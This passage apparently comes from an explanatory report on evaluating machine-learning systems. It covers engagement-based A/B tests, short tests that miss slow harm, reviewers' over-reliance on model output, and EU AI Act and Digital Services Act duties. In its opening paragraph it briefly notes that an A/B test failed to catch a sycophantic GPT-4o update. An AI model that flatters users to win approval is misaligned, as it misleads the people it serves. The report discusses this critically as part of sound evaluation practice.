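and the test measures only the total. Suppose a shop tries sensational product headlines. For every 100 visitors, clicks that people find useful fall from 15 to 14, while clicks they regret rise from 5 to 9. Total clicks rise from 20 to 23, so the new headlines win. Testing them on ten million visitors would make the three extra clicks more certain without revealing that the shop had become less useful. (These numbers are invented.) OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update had a similar weakness.

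An A/B test on the target can still catch a generalisation failure, such as a model that predicted clicks well on old records but fails to increase clicks from real visitors. To catch a specification failure, the shop needs a measure that was not used in training, such as returned goods, complaints or a survey of a random sample of customers.

### Short tests and slow harm

Most companies' tests are also short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, cites a finding that most experiments at 13 organisations lasted two weeks or less. On social media, a ranking change can take about a month to reach half its final effect on the number of daily visitors.

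Facebook ran a much longer experiment, in which a randomly chosen group of users got a feed ranked with fewer of the usual quality terms. The biggest effects came from switching off the terms for clickbait and for pages full of advertisements. After one month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts shown to them, so a one-month test would have supported removing the quality terms. After two years, they were less active than other users.

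A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that clickbait immediately raises activity by 0.5%, while people slowly lose patience, which eventually costs 1%. If half of that loss appears within six months, half of the remainder in the next six, and so on, the net effect after *t* months, in per cent, is

$$0.5 - \big(1 - 2^{-t/6}\big)$$

After two weeks the test shows a gain of about 0.45%. The gain disappears at six months, and after two years there is a loss of 0.44%.

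Facebook also saw the opposite pattern when it began sending only relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

The workshop's experts think such reversals are rare. In 200 Netflix tests, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Microsoft found no experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. Effects more often change in size. One change at Pinterest raised daily visits by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes a seven-week test of WeChat's search feature in which a sharp early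 gain levelled off and shrank slightly.

The Netflix result is only partly reassuring, because two months would also have been too short to detect a loss that took two years to appear. The experts also listed changes to signals of content quality among the cases where reversals are more likely. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few such experiments can help a company check whether its short tests are reliable.

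Facebook discovered the problem because its users eventually became less active. If people get angrier but keep visiting, a test that counts only visits won't reveal the harm, however long it runs.

### Do human reviewers catch a model's errors?

Organisations often say that a person checks the model's output or makes the final decision. That person can make errors of *commission*, by following wrong advice, and errors of *omission*, by missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a systematic review of medical decision-support systems that found that wrong advice leads to errors of commission.

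Reviewers can trust a model too much or largely ignore it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three studies of this problem. In an aviation experiment by Skitka and colleagues in 1999, people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Green and Chen (2019) gave members of the public case files on defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and participants could not reliably judge the accuracy of its predictions or their own. In Kentucky, judges adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back to their old habits.

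Even a reviewer who catches many errors can make the results worse. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 applications wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 of those, but also changes 3% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds about 29 new errors. The total rises from 50 to 59. If the model is wrong in a share *e* of cases and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors, review helps only if the share of correct decisions she spoils is below

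$$\frac{e\,c}{1-e}$$

which here is about 2.1%. The more accurate the model, the harder this is to achieve. A university could estimate both shares during a pilot by mixing in applications to which experts have already agreed the right answer, including some that the model gets wrong.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, showing reviewers an explanation of the model's output can increase over-reliance, although explanations reduce it when checking the output is much easier than doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the model's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. Virginia Tech's check for disagreement between human and model scores therefore works best if the reader scores the essay without seeing the model's mark.

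The evidence has gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds over-reliance in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but says the extent seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments use artificial checking tasks. An admissions officer might be more careful than a participant in an online experiment because she has to defend her decisions, or less careful because she is tired after reading hundreds of files.

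Careful review still won't correct an error that the reviewers share with the model, as the panel at St George's did.

### What the EU AI Act will require of admissions systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that decide who gets into a school or university as high-risk. Its requirements for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also revised the Act's article on data but did not change the articles on risk management, human oversight and accuracy.

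| Duty | Main requirements | Failures it could catch | Failures it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management and testing (Article 9) | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and test before release against measures and thresholds set in advance | Shortcuts and distribution shift, if the tests include other years and places | A wrong target, if the tests measure agreement with it |
| Data (Article 10) | State what the data are supposed to measure, and check for bias, gaps and unrepresentative records | Biased labels, poor proxies, groups missing from the records | Misleading patterns that nobody suspects |
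| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let people understand the system's limits, guard against over-reliance and override its output | Obvious mistakes in individual cases | Errors that reviewers share with the model |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Keep accuracy at an appropriate level, and limit feedback loops in systems that go on learning | Decay over time, runaway feedback loops | Accurate prediction of a bad target |

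The duty on data comes closest to addressing specification failures. A developer in St George's position would have to state what the panel's gradings were supposed to measure and check the gradings for bias, but might still wrongly state that they measured merit.

Checking for bias may require information about ethnic origin, which European law normally protects. Article 4a, which the 2026 regulation added, lets developers use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. With these data, developers could compare groups, which St George's could not do from its application forms.

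*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* also requires public authorities to assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. A university covered by this duty would have to consider which applicants the system might harm and how they could complain. The assessment could reveal that the system has the wrong target if the university asks people outside the admissions office.

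Article 60 allows developers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before release. The test can normally last up to six months and be extended once by up to another six. Participants must give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output. A university could use such a test to study how staff respond to a model's scores, but a year is too short to find out whether the students the model favours graduate.

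None of these duties requires a trial to show that the system improves outcomes. A dropout warning system like Wisconsin's could be accurate, well documented and open to human override, and still not help any pupils graduate.

The duties apply to a system already in use on 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private university could therefore keep using an unchanged program without meeting the duties. The National Law Review nevertheless warns organisations not to treat the postponement as a general pause in AI regulation.

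### Recommender systems under the Digital Services Act

Ordinary product and feed recommendations are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. But the EU's Digital Services Act covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including online shops and social media. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the *systemic risks* of their services every year, and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must consider how their recommender systems work. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, and Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit.

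Under the 2026 regulation, checks on AI systems built into very large platforms start with these assessments and audits. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises such systems, can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

Systemic risks include harm to fundamental rights, public debate, elections and people's mental well-being. An assessment could therefore detect that a feed spreads hostile political posts, provided the platform measures hostility or asks users how the feed affects them. If the assessment examines only engagement, it will miss the same harms as an A/B test on engagement. Yearly assessments could also reveal harm that develops slowly, but only if the platform keeps a comparison group for long enough, as Facebook did.

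Recommending televisions to someone who has just bought one is very unlikely to count as a systemic risk. Under the law, it is up to the shop to check whether its customers find the recommendations useful.
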